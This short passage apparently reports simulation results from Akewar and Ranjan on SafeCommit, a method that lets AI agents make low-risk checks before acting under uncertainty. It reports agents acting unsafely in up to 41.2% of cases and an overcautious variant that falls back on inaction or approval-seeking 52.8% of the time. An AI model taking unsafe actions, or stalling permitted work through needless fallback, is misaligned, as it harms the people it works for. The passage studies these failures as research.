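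An agent that uses its fallback too often is useless. In Akewar and Ranjan's simulations, an agent that acted on the most likely state of the world did something unsafe in 41.2% of cases. Requiring actions to be safe in every plausible state cut this to 2.5%, but the agent then fell back on doing nothing or asking for approval 52.8% of the time. The full version of SafeCommit can first make a low-risk check, such as looking up who owns a folder. It acted unsafely in 2.6% of cases, completed the task in the other 97.4% and never needed the fallback. In the simulator, these checks were reliable and the true state was always among those the agent considered, so a real agent would probably have to fall back more often.
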